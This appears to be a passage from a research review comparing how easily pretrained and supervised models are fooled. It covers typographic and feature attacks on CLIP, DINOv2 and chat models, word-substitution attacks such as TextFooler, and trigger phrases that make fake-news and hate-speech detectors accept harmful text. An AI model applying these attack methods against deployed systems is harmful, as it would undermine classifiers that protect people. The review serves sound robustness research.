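- **Labelled data and resolution.** An accuracy of 84.2% is unusually high for a ViT-B/16 trained only on the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The supervised model may have trained first on a larger labelled collection and may take larger images. An image of 384 × 384 pixels has 442,368 colour values, almost three times as many as one of 224 × 224, which in a linear model would make the same budget almost three times as effective. If the supervised ViT did use larger images, this should have made it easier to fool, so resolution wouldn't explain its advantage over CLIP.

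- **Clean accuracy.** The supervised models were 14 to 17 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. Schlarmann's CLIP has nearly the same clean accuracy as a supervised ResNet-50 (74.9% against 76.1%), but comparing those two would replace the difference in accuracy with one in architecture and size.

- **Choice of captions and images.** Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 architecture and different training data. Their error rates on initially correct images ranged from 13.2% to 25.8% under noise, blur and similar damage of medium severity. These were not pixel attacks, but a twofold range within one architecture is reason enough not to extend results for OpenAI's CLIP to every image-caption model.

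A cleaner experiment would train one architecture twice on the same photographs, once with class labels and once with captions, and attack both models with AutoAttack at several perturbation limits below 1/255. Using a linear probe on each encoder would also remove the difference in classifiers.

### Newer models and tests

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that attacks SigLIP or a later image-caption model alongside an undefended supervised classifier using such small pixel changes. Zimmerli's group tested SigLIP, but with changes that people can see. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares the features of CLIP, DINOv2 and other encoders before and after ordinary edits such as JPEG compression, which are not designed to fool the models.

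*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP's similarity scores between an image and a set of phrases to detect whether someone has altered the image to fool another classifier. The method relies on the observation that imperceptible perturbations shift CLIP's features in a non-random way. This is compatible with the small losses under transfer attacks, because features can move far enough to be detected without crossing a class boundary. The study's abstract doesn't compare CLIP with supervised encoders, whose features may shift just as much.

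## Does pretraining allow attacks that supervised classifiers do not face?

Training on captions creates a weakness that ordinary supervised classifiers barely have. CLIP learns to read text in images, so writing the wrong word on an object can make it misclassify the object. Sharing pretrained encoders creates another risk, because an attacker can distort an encoder's features without knowing what the encoder is used for. That attack doesn't depend on training without labels, and there is little reason to think supervised encoders resist it better.

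### How captions teach a model to read

In a typographic attack, someone puts readable text in a picture to fool a model. The attack needs no gradients and has no perturbation budget, but the result is an adversarial example because a person who sees a clock next to a note that reads "taxi" will still call it a clock.

CLIP learns to match images with their captions, so if a photograph shows a shop's name and the caption repeats it, CLIP can easily find the match by recognising the letters. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, and found text in around 50% of the images. Around 30% of the words in the captions also appeared in the images. The researchers then trained CLIP models on subsets of LAION that differed in how much the captions repeated text from the images. Training on captions that repeated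 this text easily produced a bias towards text and made the models worse at connecting language with what the pictures show.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, searched for the images that most strongly activate individual neurons in CLIP. They found neurons that respond to one concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". According to OpenAI's summary of the work, activating this second neuron could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, and handwritten words often fooled the model too. The attacks worked with linear probes as well as in zero-shot classification, so the weakness can't come only from using text as the final layer.

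### Written words on test photographs

Wang and colleagues ran typographic attacks on the four pairs of models they had compared under pixel attacks. For each ImageNet photograph, they picked a random wrong class and wrote its name at eight random places in the picture.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with text | Chose the written class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 0.03% |
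| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| Supervised ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 69.7% | 0.03% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 25.3% | 37.8% |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.02% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 45.1% | 13.1% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 80.1% | 0.02% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.9% | 45.6% | 25.1% |

The supervised models lost 5% to 10% of their clean accuracy. CLIP's ViTs lost about 30% and its ResNets about 60%, so the gap is far too large for differences in clean accuracy to explain.

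The meaning of the words seems to have had no effect on the supervised models. They chose the written class for 0.02% to 0.03% of images, the same rate as if their errors had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes. The letters probably caused errors only by covering parts of the object.

On CIFAR-10, the supervised ResNet-50 chose the class written on the image for only 8.2% of images, slightly less than the 9.6% expected if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. CLIP's ResNet-50 chose the written class for 99.4% of the same images. The text reduced the supervised network's accuracy to 13.9%, but that drop alone doesn't show that the typographic attack worked, because four copies of a word hide much of a 32 × 32 pixel image.

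### Text that supervised models do respond to

Supervised classifiers also respond to some text in images. Some ImageNet photographs have Chinese watermarks, which are common in the class "carton". *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, an older supervised network, uses these watermarks as evidence that an image shows a carton.

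*Mark My Words* (2023) found this problem in several of the 20 ImageNet networks it tested. In these networks, including a ResNet-18, some class scores separated images with Chinese watermarks from images without them almost perfectly (above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). An attacker could exploit this by adding Chinese characters to a picture, although a higher score for "carton" won't always change the prediction. The attacker also can't choose any class by writing its name, as is possible with CLIP, because supervised training teaches a response to text only where the text happens to go with a label.

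Training on images with captions may make a model less reliant on visual shortcuts, such as marks that tend to appear with a label. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) added a different symbol to chest X-rays for each of five labels. The symbols usually matched the labels during training, so a model could learn to rely on them. In the test X-rays, the symbol was for a condition the patient did not have. Pretraining on images and text reduced the models' reliance on the symbols. A model that has learned from text may therefore be harder to mislead with arbitrary marks, even if it is easier to mislead with words.

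Training without labels also does not seem to be enough to create the typographic weakness. *SwordBench* (2026) overlays class names such as "church" on ImageNet photographs in transparent letters, and treats this text as a safety risk only for models that learned from captions, such as CLIP and SigLIP. Its explanation is that DINOv2, which trains on images alone, does not learn to pay attention to text. This hypothesis is plausible because nothing in DINOv2's training directly connects the letters of "church" with pictures of churches.

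### Why some image-caption models resist better

The weakness varies greatly between image-caption models. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They made a clean version of each of the 1,162 photographs by covering the writing with the note's colour. The models chose between two descriptions, one naming the object and the other the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

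Across 99 image-caption models, the handwritten words reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Thirteen of these models were trained on only 13 or 128 million image-caption pairs. None of them lost more than 0.6 points, and most did slightly better with the word visible. They probably resisted the attack because they had not learned to read, though they also recognised the objects in only 73% to 91% of the clean photographs. The other 86 models lost about 30 points on average.

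OpenAI's original CLIP models were among the most vulnerable. The accuracy of the largest ViT in that family fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, which means it labeled about two-thirds of the photographs with the written word.

The choice of training data made a large difference. The models in the next table share the ViT-B/16 architecture, and each was trained on about a billion image-caption pairs. The pairs came from one web collection, CommonPool, but the developers filtered it differently.

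| How developers filtered the training pairs | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|
| By overlap of captions with ImageNet classes | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| By similarity of images to ImageNet classes | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| Not at all | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| With LAION's selection rules | 97.6% | 79.2% |
| By how well OpenAI's CLIP thought image and caption matched | 98.5% | 71.2% |

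Accuracy without the word hardly varied, so the 20-point range with the word must come mostly from the data. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering with OpenAI's CLIP passes CLIP's weakness on to the new model. This is likely because, in the LAION study, text in the image was the dominant influence on the similarity score among the 5% of LAION-2B pairs that scored highest. A filter that keeps high-scoring pairs therefore favours captions that repeat the text in the image, which teach a model to read. But filtering also changes the number and variety of the images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of repeated text.

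The evidence on architecture is weaker:

- **Training method.** SigLIP models averaged 75.8% with the word visible and CLIP models trained on the same data averaged 69.0%. These averages cover only two models each, and the smaller SigLIP model was just one point better than its CLIP counterpart.

- **ResNets and ViTs.** OpenAI's ViTs averaged 43.6% and its ResNets 35.8%. Most of this difference comes from ViT-B/32, at 60.8%. The other three ViTs averaged 37.9%.

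- **Patch size.** ViT-B/32 divides the image into larger patches than the other ViTs do. Westerhoff's group found that models with smaller patches were generally easier to fool, perhaps because they can make out letters better. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, CLIP's ViT-B/32 also chose the written class about half as often as its ViT-B/16.

- **Number of parameters.** Among the 99 models, size had no clear correlation with accuracy under attack.

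Westerhoff's group also replaced the handwriting with the same words in a computer font. The digital text lowered accuracy by 36 points on average, compared with 26 for handwriting. For the models that did well on clean photographs, the two kinds of text had the same outcome on about 85% of images. Digital text is a useful substitute for handwriting, but tests that use it may exaggerate how well handwritten attacks would work.

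### Training or editing the model to ignore text

If reading causes the weakness, a model that learns less about text should be harder to fool. *Less is More* (2023) reports that CLIP was harder to fool when researchers filtered images with text out of its training data or blurred the text. For the test, they labeled each ImageNet picture with the name of the class that OpenAI's CLIP most often confused with the correct one. The improvement supports the caption explanation, although a model that can't read will also do worse when the text is informative, as on a road sign.

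Researchers can also alter a finished model. A ViT passes information between parts of the image through components called attention heads, and collects a summary in a vector called the class token. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the typographic weakness to particular heads in the second half of CLIP's layers that pass information about written text to the class token. Switching these heads off improved performance by up to 22.06% on a typographic test, without further training. Because only those heads change, this is stronger evidence of what causes the errors than a comparison of finished models. But an improvement of that size might not restore all the accuracy that the most vulnerable models lose.

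### Attacking the features of a shared encoder

Many developers build different applications on the same public encoder, and anyone can download its weights. An attacker can then look for a small change δ to an image x that moves the encoder's features e(x) as far as possible:

max ‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Unlike the ordinary attack, this problem includes neither the correct label y nor the classifier h, so the attacker doesn't have to know whether an application sorts images, outlines objects or answers questions about them. Moving the features does not guarantee an error, since an application may ignore the direction of the change, but a large enough change will usually affect something the application relies on.

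In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with attacks made for a particular task. They measured the change in features as an angle, after subtracting the average feature vector because the features of some encoders all point in roughly the same direction. The table shows results for a small DINOv2 model on Pascal VOC. The typical change to a colour value was about 2.5 steps out of 255.

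| What the attack aimed to change | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| The predicted class | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| The segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| The class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| The features of the patches | 0.1% | 11.6% |

Attacking the patch features damaged each task almost as much as an attack designed for that task. The segmentation attack, by contrast, left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

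The same method worked on very different applications. In a system that used the small DINOv2 model to find pictures of the same building, it cut average precision on the easiest searches from 82.1% to 0.6%. It also cut zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 56.0% to 0.03%.

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with DINO and DINOv2 at a budget of 8/255. For the larger of the two DINOv2 models, a feature attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 98% to 4% and the segmentation score on Pascal VOC from 0.83 to 0.00. In depth estimation, where the model predicts how far away each part of the scene is, the error rose from 0.46 to 1.29 under the feature attack and to 2.74 under an attack designed for depth. Knowing the task can therefore still help the attacker considerably. The feature attack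 also required knowing roughly what kind of task it was, because it targeted the class token for classification and the patch features for the other tasks.

The attack usually needs the weights of the encoder that the application uses. When Pulfer and colleagues computed changes on one encoder and tried them on another, most had little effect, with occasional exceptions such as DINO and MSN, another self-supervised method. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) reports strong transfer, even between CLIP and DINOv2, but its attacks were meant to fool a detector that decides whether an image belongs to any of the classes the application handles. That may take a less specific change than making a classifier choose a wrong class.

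Fine-tuning can also limit these attacks. Pulfer's group attacked the public version of DINOv2 and tested the altered images on versions they had trained further. On these images, a classifier using the unchanged encoder had 0.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 92.4% after they fine-tuned all the weights, but only 10.4% with LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it keeps the original weights and trains only small additions to them. The results for MAE and MSN followed the same pattern. Full fine-tuning protects an application from attacks computed on the public encoder, but an attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could compute a new attack on those.

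### Would a supervised encoder resist better?

Neither study attacked a supervised ImageNet encoder in the same way, so they can't show that self-supervised encoders are more vulnerable. All 18 encoders in Pulfer's benchmark were self-supervised, and Kowalczuk's group benchmarked DINO and DINOv2. With perturbations of 8/255, undefended supervised networks also lose almost all their accuracy to ordinary attacks, so a direct comparison would need smaller perturbations to reveal a difference.

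The closest comparison is SSP, the universal attack on internal features. In tests by Çağatan's group, it did more damage to the supervised ResNet-50 than to any of the seven self-supervised ones. A feature attack computed separately for each image might rank the models differently, but the SSP result is evidence against the idea that labels protect an encoder's features.

There is no obvious reason why attacks on features should be limited to self-supervised encoders, since every layer of a supervised network also produces features that an attacker can try to change. Developers have long reused supervised ImageNet networks for other tasks, so sharing one network across applications was a risk before self-supervised encoders became common. Pretraining increases this risk because one encoder now serves more applications, often with its weights unchanged.

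### Why chat models inherit the weakness

Many models that answer questions about pictures combine an existing image encoder e with a language model g. Given a picture x and a question q, the model's answer is g(e(x), q), so g receives only the encoder's features of the picture. If an attacker adds a pixel perturbation δ that makes e(x + δ) resemble the features of another picture, g has no independent way to detect the change.

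PaliGemma combines a SigLIP image encoder with Google's Gemma language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the encoder, and the model's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions that ask for a number. Given a photograph of three dogs sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant, the attacked model described a cat eating a dead mouse on a table.

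Typographic attacks work differently because the picture really contains both the object and the word. A language model may be able to tell them apart if the features preserve both. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this with their sticky-note photographs by asking each model to choose between the object and the written word.

| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|
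| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The OpenAI encoder used in all three LLaVA models had only 33.9% accuracy in zero-shot classification, but the largest LLaVA reached 84.9%. The encoder's features must therefore still contain much information about the object, unless LLaVA's training changed the encoder. A chat model inherits the encoder's strong response to text, but the language model can partly correct it.

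Westerhoff's group attributes this correction to larger language models, but the trend is uneven. LLaVA did not improve between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Gemma got worse between 4 and 12 billion. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA also uses a language model from a different family, Yi, so size may not be the only reason for its advantage. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, did worse than the largest LLaVA and Gemma models.

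A chat model built on a more resistant encoder isn't necessarily more resistant itself. Westerhoff's group trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 with an encoder whose accuracy had dropped by only 25 points when handwritten words were added to images, compared with 65 for OpenAI's encoder. The new version had 45.5% accuracy under attack, against 54.7% for the original. Its accuracy on clean photographs was also lower (89.7% against 97.2%), and the handwritten words lowered both versions' accuracy by slightly more than 40 points. The experiment used one small language model and no tuning of the training settings, so the new encoder may have been a poor fit. Telling chat models not to be fooled by typographic attacks didn't help much either.

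Of the three commercial models in the table, GPT-4o lost 2.7 points, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2 and GPT-4o mini lost 14.7. Their developers have not published the encoders, so outsiders can't tell whether a better encoder, a better language model or specific training explains the smaller losses. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The test used simple English notes placed beside the object, and a more elaborate attack might work better.

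## Are pretrained language models easier to fool than text classifiers trained only on labels?

In the studies that tested both, pretrained language models were usually harder to fool than classifiers trained only on labelled texts, but they were still easy to fool. In 2019, word substitutions reduced the accuracy of BERT, an early pretrained model, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews, while two older kinds of network fell to about 3%. It is less clear whether large models given only an instruction are even harder to fool, because the best-known test used examples built to fool other models.

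### Why text has no natural ε

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector, so an attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient for text as well as for images. But a small step from the vector for "good" usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker has to substitute another word, and the nearest one may mean something different.

Attacks on text therefore limit the change in meaning. For a text X, an altered text X′ and a classifier F, the attacker looks for

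F(X′) ≠ F(X) subject to Sim(X, X′) ≥ s

Here Sim is a similarity score, usually computed by another model, and s is the lowest score the researcher accepts. No value of s guarantees that the correct answer stays the same. Replacing one word in a long article may change nothing important, but it can make a short sentence like "a kid is running" false. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) raise this problem in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, since nobody can say how many words of a real news story can be replaced before it stops being credible.

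*Evasion Attacks* (2026) notes that language models are also very sensitive to tokenisation, the way software splits a text into pieces before the model processes it. A typo that a reader barely notices, such as "supreb", may reach the model as several unfamiliar fragments instead of one familiar word.

### A substitution attack on a film review

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. It is a black-box attack that needs only the predicted class and the classifier's confidence. Suppose the target is this invented review:

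*The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me.*

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier again. A word's importance is how much deleting it lowers the probability of the correct class. If the deletion alone changes the prediction, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new class's probability. The numbers below are also invented.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
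|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | |
| superb | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| moved | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| acting | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| thin | 0.98 | −0.04 |

TextFooler skips function words such as "the" and starts with the most important word, "superb". It looks up to 50 close synonyms in a collection of word vectors and keeps those with the same part of speech. A separate sentence encoder then checks that the whole review still means roughly the same. Each substitute that passes goes to the classifier.

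Suppose no substitute for "superb" changes the prediction, but "wondrous" lowers the probability of "positive" the most, to 0.71. TextFooler keeps it and turns to "moved". "Relocated" fails the check on meaning, "touched" lowers the probability to 0.58, and "stirred" lowers it to 0.44, so the classifier now answers "negative". The adversarial example is:

*The plot is thin, but the acting is wondrous and the ending stirred me.*

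A person would still call this review positive. If the attack tested ten substitutes for each of the two words on the classifier, it took 35 queries: one for the original review, 14 for the deletions and 20 for the substitutes.

The attack depends heavily on how it ranks words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. A test that adds random synonyms or typos to a text is therefore a poor measure of how the classifier would do against someone trying to fool it.

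### Three ways to build a text classifier

- **Trained from scratch.** The network starts with random weights and learns the task only from labelled examples.

- **Pretrained and fine-tuned.** The model first learns from raw text, then trains further on the same labelled examples. Comparing it with a network trained from scratch shows what pretraining adds, provided that the two are otherwise alike.

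- **Only prompted.** The user writes an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and the model's reply is the classification. The model needs no labelled examples of the task. But chat models such as ChatGPT have also trained on human feedback and on examples of instructions, so they are not free of human judgements.

### TextFooler against older networks and BERT

Jin's group attacked three classifiers on 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets. The classifiers were a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words; an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word; and BERT, which had learned to predict hidden words before fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

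| Dataset | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 78.0% → 2.8% (123) | 80.7% → 3.1% (126) | 86.0% → 11.5% (166) |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 89.2% → 0.0% (524) | 89.8% → 0.3% (666) | 90.9% → 13.6% (1,134) |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.8% → 1.1% (487) | 96.0% → 2.1% (629) | 97.0% → 6.6% (827) |
| News topics (AG) | 91.5% → 1.5% (228) | 91.3% → 3.8% (273) | 94.2% → 12.5% (357) |
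| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% (3,367) | 94.0% → 16.4% (3,343) | 97.8% → 19.3% (4,403) |

BERT had the highest accuracy under attack and the smallest relative drop on every dataset. TextFooler needed 1.3 to 2.2 times as many queries to fool BERT as to fool the convolutional network, and it had to replace a larger share of the words (6.1% versus 3.5% on long film reviews).

The advantage almost disappeared in textual entailment, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. On the SNLI dataset, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, and that of two older networks from 86.5% to 5.1% and from 84.3% to 3.5%. The attacked sentences averaged only eight words, so each substitution changed a large part of the text.

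This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. BERT had 110 million parameters and a different architecture from the other networks, and the comparison included no version of BERT trained on these tasks from random weights. The weaker classifiers, the convolutional network and the LSTM, also benefited somewhat from unlabelled data, because both used GloVe word vectors that another group had computed from six billion words of text.

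### Networks that really started from scratch

Przybyła and colleagues trained an LSTM from random weights, including its word vectors, and compared it with a fine-tuned BERT on recognising hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. They ran eight attacks, including TextFooler, directly against both models.

To avoid choosing a limit on similarity, the researchers gave each altered text a score:

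score = (1 if the decision changed, otherwise 0) × similarity in meaning × similarity in spelling

The table gives the average for the most successful attack. A high average means that small changes often fool the classifier. In the untargeted test, any change in the classifier's decision counted as a success. The targeted test used only harmful texts that the classifier had recognised correctly, and the attack had to make them pass as credible.

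| Task | LSTM, untargeted | BERT, untargeted | LSTM, targeted | BERT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Propaganda | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| False claims | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Rumours | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The LSTM was easier to fool in all eight comparisons. It was also easier to fool than two fine-tuned Gemma models, although these much larger models were often easier to fool than BERT. In one case, the attack only changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left". The LSTM had classified the original sentence as propaganda with 95% confidence, but it narrowly classified the changed sentence as not propaganda.

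The LSTM was less accurate than BERT on ordinary texts, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the targeted test started only from texts the model had classified correctly. Tokenisation can't explain it either, because both models used BERT's tokeniser. Size and architecture could still matter, since the LSTM had only about a million parameters.

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of scam text messages, also found pretrained transformers harder to fool than classifiers based mostly on word counts. The transformers included multilingual models related to BERT. The strongest attacks on spelling and structure made some of the word-count classifiers almost useless, while the transformers' performance fell much less. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0024), although the published test statistics imply only 54 pairwise comparisons.

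The study attributes part of this advantage to tokenisation. A word-count classifier treats a misspelled word as unknown, whereas a transformer can still use its fragments. If so, some of the benefit would remain without pretraining, because it comes from how the tokeniser splits words. High accuracy on clean messages did not predict robustness. Among the classical classifiers, the least accurate, which combined a convolutional network with an LSTM, lost the least under attack.

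### How many adversarial texts are valid?

All these figures assume that the altered texts keep their original labels. Jin and colleagues asked people to classify 100 film reviews altered to fool the LSTM and 100 SNLI examples altered to fool BERT. Their labels matched the originals' for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples. In one failure, TextFooler turned "One man shows the ransom money" into "One man testify the ransom money".

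Przybyła's group examined 80 texts that had fooled the LSTM and judged that 17.5% had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. The share was 40% for rumours and zero for propaganda. These were the highest-scoring examples from one of the strongest attacks, so the share is probably higher among average examples.

The strictest check comes from AdvGLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Adversarial GLUE*. They altered texts from five tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. The tasks cover sentiment, duplicate questions and whether one text follows from or answers another. The altered texts had to pass several filters:

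1. An example made to fool one of three surrogate models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models) also had to fool the other two.
2. Word-level attacks could change no more than 15% of the words, and sentence-level attacks had to stay close to the original in meaning.
3. At least four of five people had to agree on the label, and it had to be the original one.

Automatic filters and human annotators together rejected about 90% of the automatically generated examples. The automatic filters alone removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to transfer or changing too many words. These figures don't support the paper's summary, which says that the rejected examples changed the meaning or misled people. Annotators rejected roughly half to two-thirds of the examples that reached them, still much more than the 8% and 15% disagreement in the TextFooler study, which counted agreement less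 strictly.

Invalid examples make a classifier look easier to fool than it is, which could distort the comparison between BERT and the older networks. TextFooler changed more words to fool BERT than to fool the older networks, and the altered texts were less similar to the originals on all five datasets. More of BERT's apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable answers to texts whose meaning had changed. If so, BERT's advantage was larger than the published one. To test this, people would have to check the altered texts for each model on the same dataset, which Jin's group did not do.

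### Prompted models on AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE later became a common way to compare fine-tuned models with prompted ones. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it without giving them examples of the tasks. The table combines those results with the earlier ones for fine-tuned models. Each clean accuracy in the last three rows is the AdvGLUE accuracy plus the published drop.

| Model | How it was adapted | Clean accuracy | AdvGLUE |
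|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | Fine-tuned | 85.8% | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa (large) | Fine-tuned | 91.4% | 50.2% |
| DeBERTa (large) | Fine-tuned | 92.7% | 60.9% |
| Best model on the leaderboard in 2023 | Fine-tuned | 92.7% | 65.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted | 79.1% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 88.3% | 78.4% |

GPT-4 was less accurate on clean texts than the best fine-tuned model but almost 13 points better on adversarial texts. Warning the models in the prompt that someone might have altered the text made no significant difference.

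These results overstate how well the prompted models would resist a determined attacker. The word substitutions were selected because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so those two models in effect faced a direct attack, while GPT-4 faced a transfer attack. Text that fools one model may rarely fool another. In the TextFooler study, BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the convolutional network and 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. Its accuracy on the same task was 13.6% when it was attacked directly.

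*DecodingTrust* shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. It built a test set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three chat models with publicly available weights. It then tested the GPT models on the altered texts.

| Model the attack was built on | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original AdvGLUE surrogates | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| StableVicuna | 59.7% | 63.3% |
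| Vicuna | 50.4% | 59.0% |
| Alpaca | 49.2% | 55.6% |

The original AdvGLUE also contains distracting sentences and examples written by people. On word-level attacks alone, GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the AdvGLUE examples and between 35% and 47% of the AdvGLUE++ examples. Even the AdvGLUE++ examples were built to fool other models, so attacks aimed directly at GPT-4 might fool it more often.

Part of the fall may come from invalid texts, because the description of AdvGLUE++ mentions no human check like the one for AdvGLUE. In the task of recognising duplicate questions, GPT-3.5 had 24.6% accuracy and GPT-4 had 23.1% on the examples built with Alpaca, although guessing would give about 50%. All three models may share a weakness. But replacing a word in one question can easily change its meaning, so that the two questions are no longer duplicates and a model that says so is marked wrong because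 of an incorrect label.

### Could the models have seen the test?

Large language models may have seen test examples during training because they learn from so much web text. The AdvGLUE test set is hidden, but its automatically altered texts start from GLUE's public development sets, which include the correct labels. A model that had memorised an original sentence and its label might still give the correct label after a word was changed. A fine-tuned BERT would have much less chance to do this. Neither study measured the size of this effect.

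Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) had an additional problem in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* because they used AdvGLUE's public development set, which had only 78 to 148 examples per task. They worried that ChatGPT's training data might include all of GLUE. The paper reports an "attack success rate", but the numbers appear to be simple error rates, because random guessing scores 50% on the two-class tasks. If so, ChatGPT misclassified 39.9% of the film reviews and 24.7% of the examples in RTE, a small entailment task.

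DeBERTa did much worse, with error rates of 66.9% and 60.5%. But the version tested had been fine-tuned for entailment in general, not for judging film reviews, so its results are weak evidence of how a classifier trained for that task would do. Several other prompted models did no better than guessing, so prompting alone did not make a model robust. GPT-J and BLOOM had identical error rates on all five tasks, which would happen if each model always gave the same answer.

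### When the prompt preserves the pretrained weakness

*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found a case where staying closer to pretraining made models easier to fool. It studied classifiers that treat a task as filling in a blank. To judge a film review, for example, the model predicts the missing word in "It was ___", where "good" counts as positive and "bad" as negative. These models had also been fine-tuned on a few labelled examples, usually 16 per class, so they sit between ordinary fine-tuned models and models that are only prompted.

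The attacker looks for a short trigger phrase that makes the original pretrained model fail to fill blanks in Wikipedia text. For words w₁, w₂ and so on that belong in the blanks, the search tries to minimise

average of log P(wᵢ | text i with its blank and the trigger t)

At each step, the attacker uses gradients to find candidate replacement words for the trigger. The attacker doesn't need the finished classifier or any labelled examples of its task. One trigger, "Videos Loading Replay", could make a fake-news detector accept a false story and a hate-speech detector accept an insult.

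Against six classifiers built on RoBERTa, at least one five-word trigger from a set of three changed the prediction for 49.9% of correctly classified texts. Random five-word phrases succeeded on about 18%. The triggers also worked against classifiers built on BERT about 41% of the time.

For conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, the researchers searched for different triggers, meant to distort the part of the pretrained model that feeds the added classification layer. These triggers succeeded on only 2.9% to 14.6% of texts, depending on the dataset, and did little better than random words. Conventional fine-tuning changed that part of the model so much that a weakness found beforehand no longer helped the attacker. Full fine-tuning of DINOv2 likewise blocked most attacks computed on the public encoder.

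TextFooler had fooled conventionally fine-tuned classifiers by attacking them directly, so the low success rates don't mean that this kind of fine-tuning makes a classifier safe. More labelled examples weakened the triggers against the blank-filling classifiers. Results varied widely between prompt templates, and templates with ordinary wording were more robust than those with only a blank.

Many triggers contain fragments of web pages, such as "Email", "Share" and "Replay". Xu and colleagues think the model learned misleading associations with these words from poorly cleaned web text. If they are right, the cause is a lack of curation more than a lack of labels, but they did not train a second model on cleaner text to test this. The triggers are also easy to notice. A filter that removed words flagged as out of place by another language model cut the success rates by 15 to 48 percentage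 points, though it also lowered the two tested classifiers' accuracy on text without triggers by 2.5 and 5 points.

### Evidence on newer models

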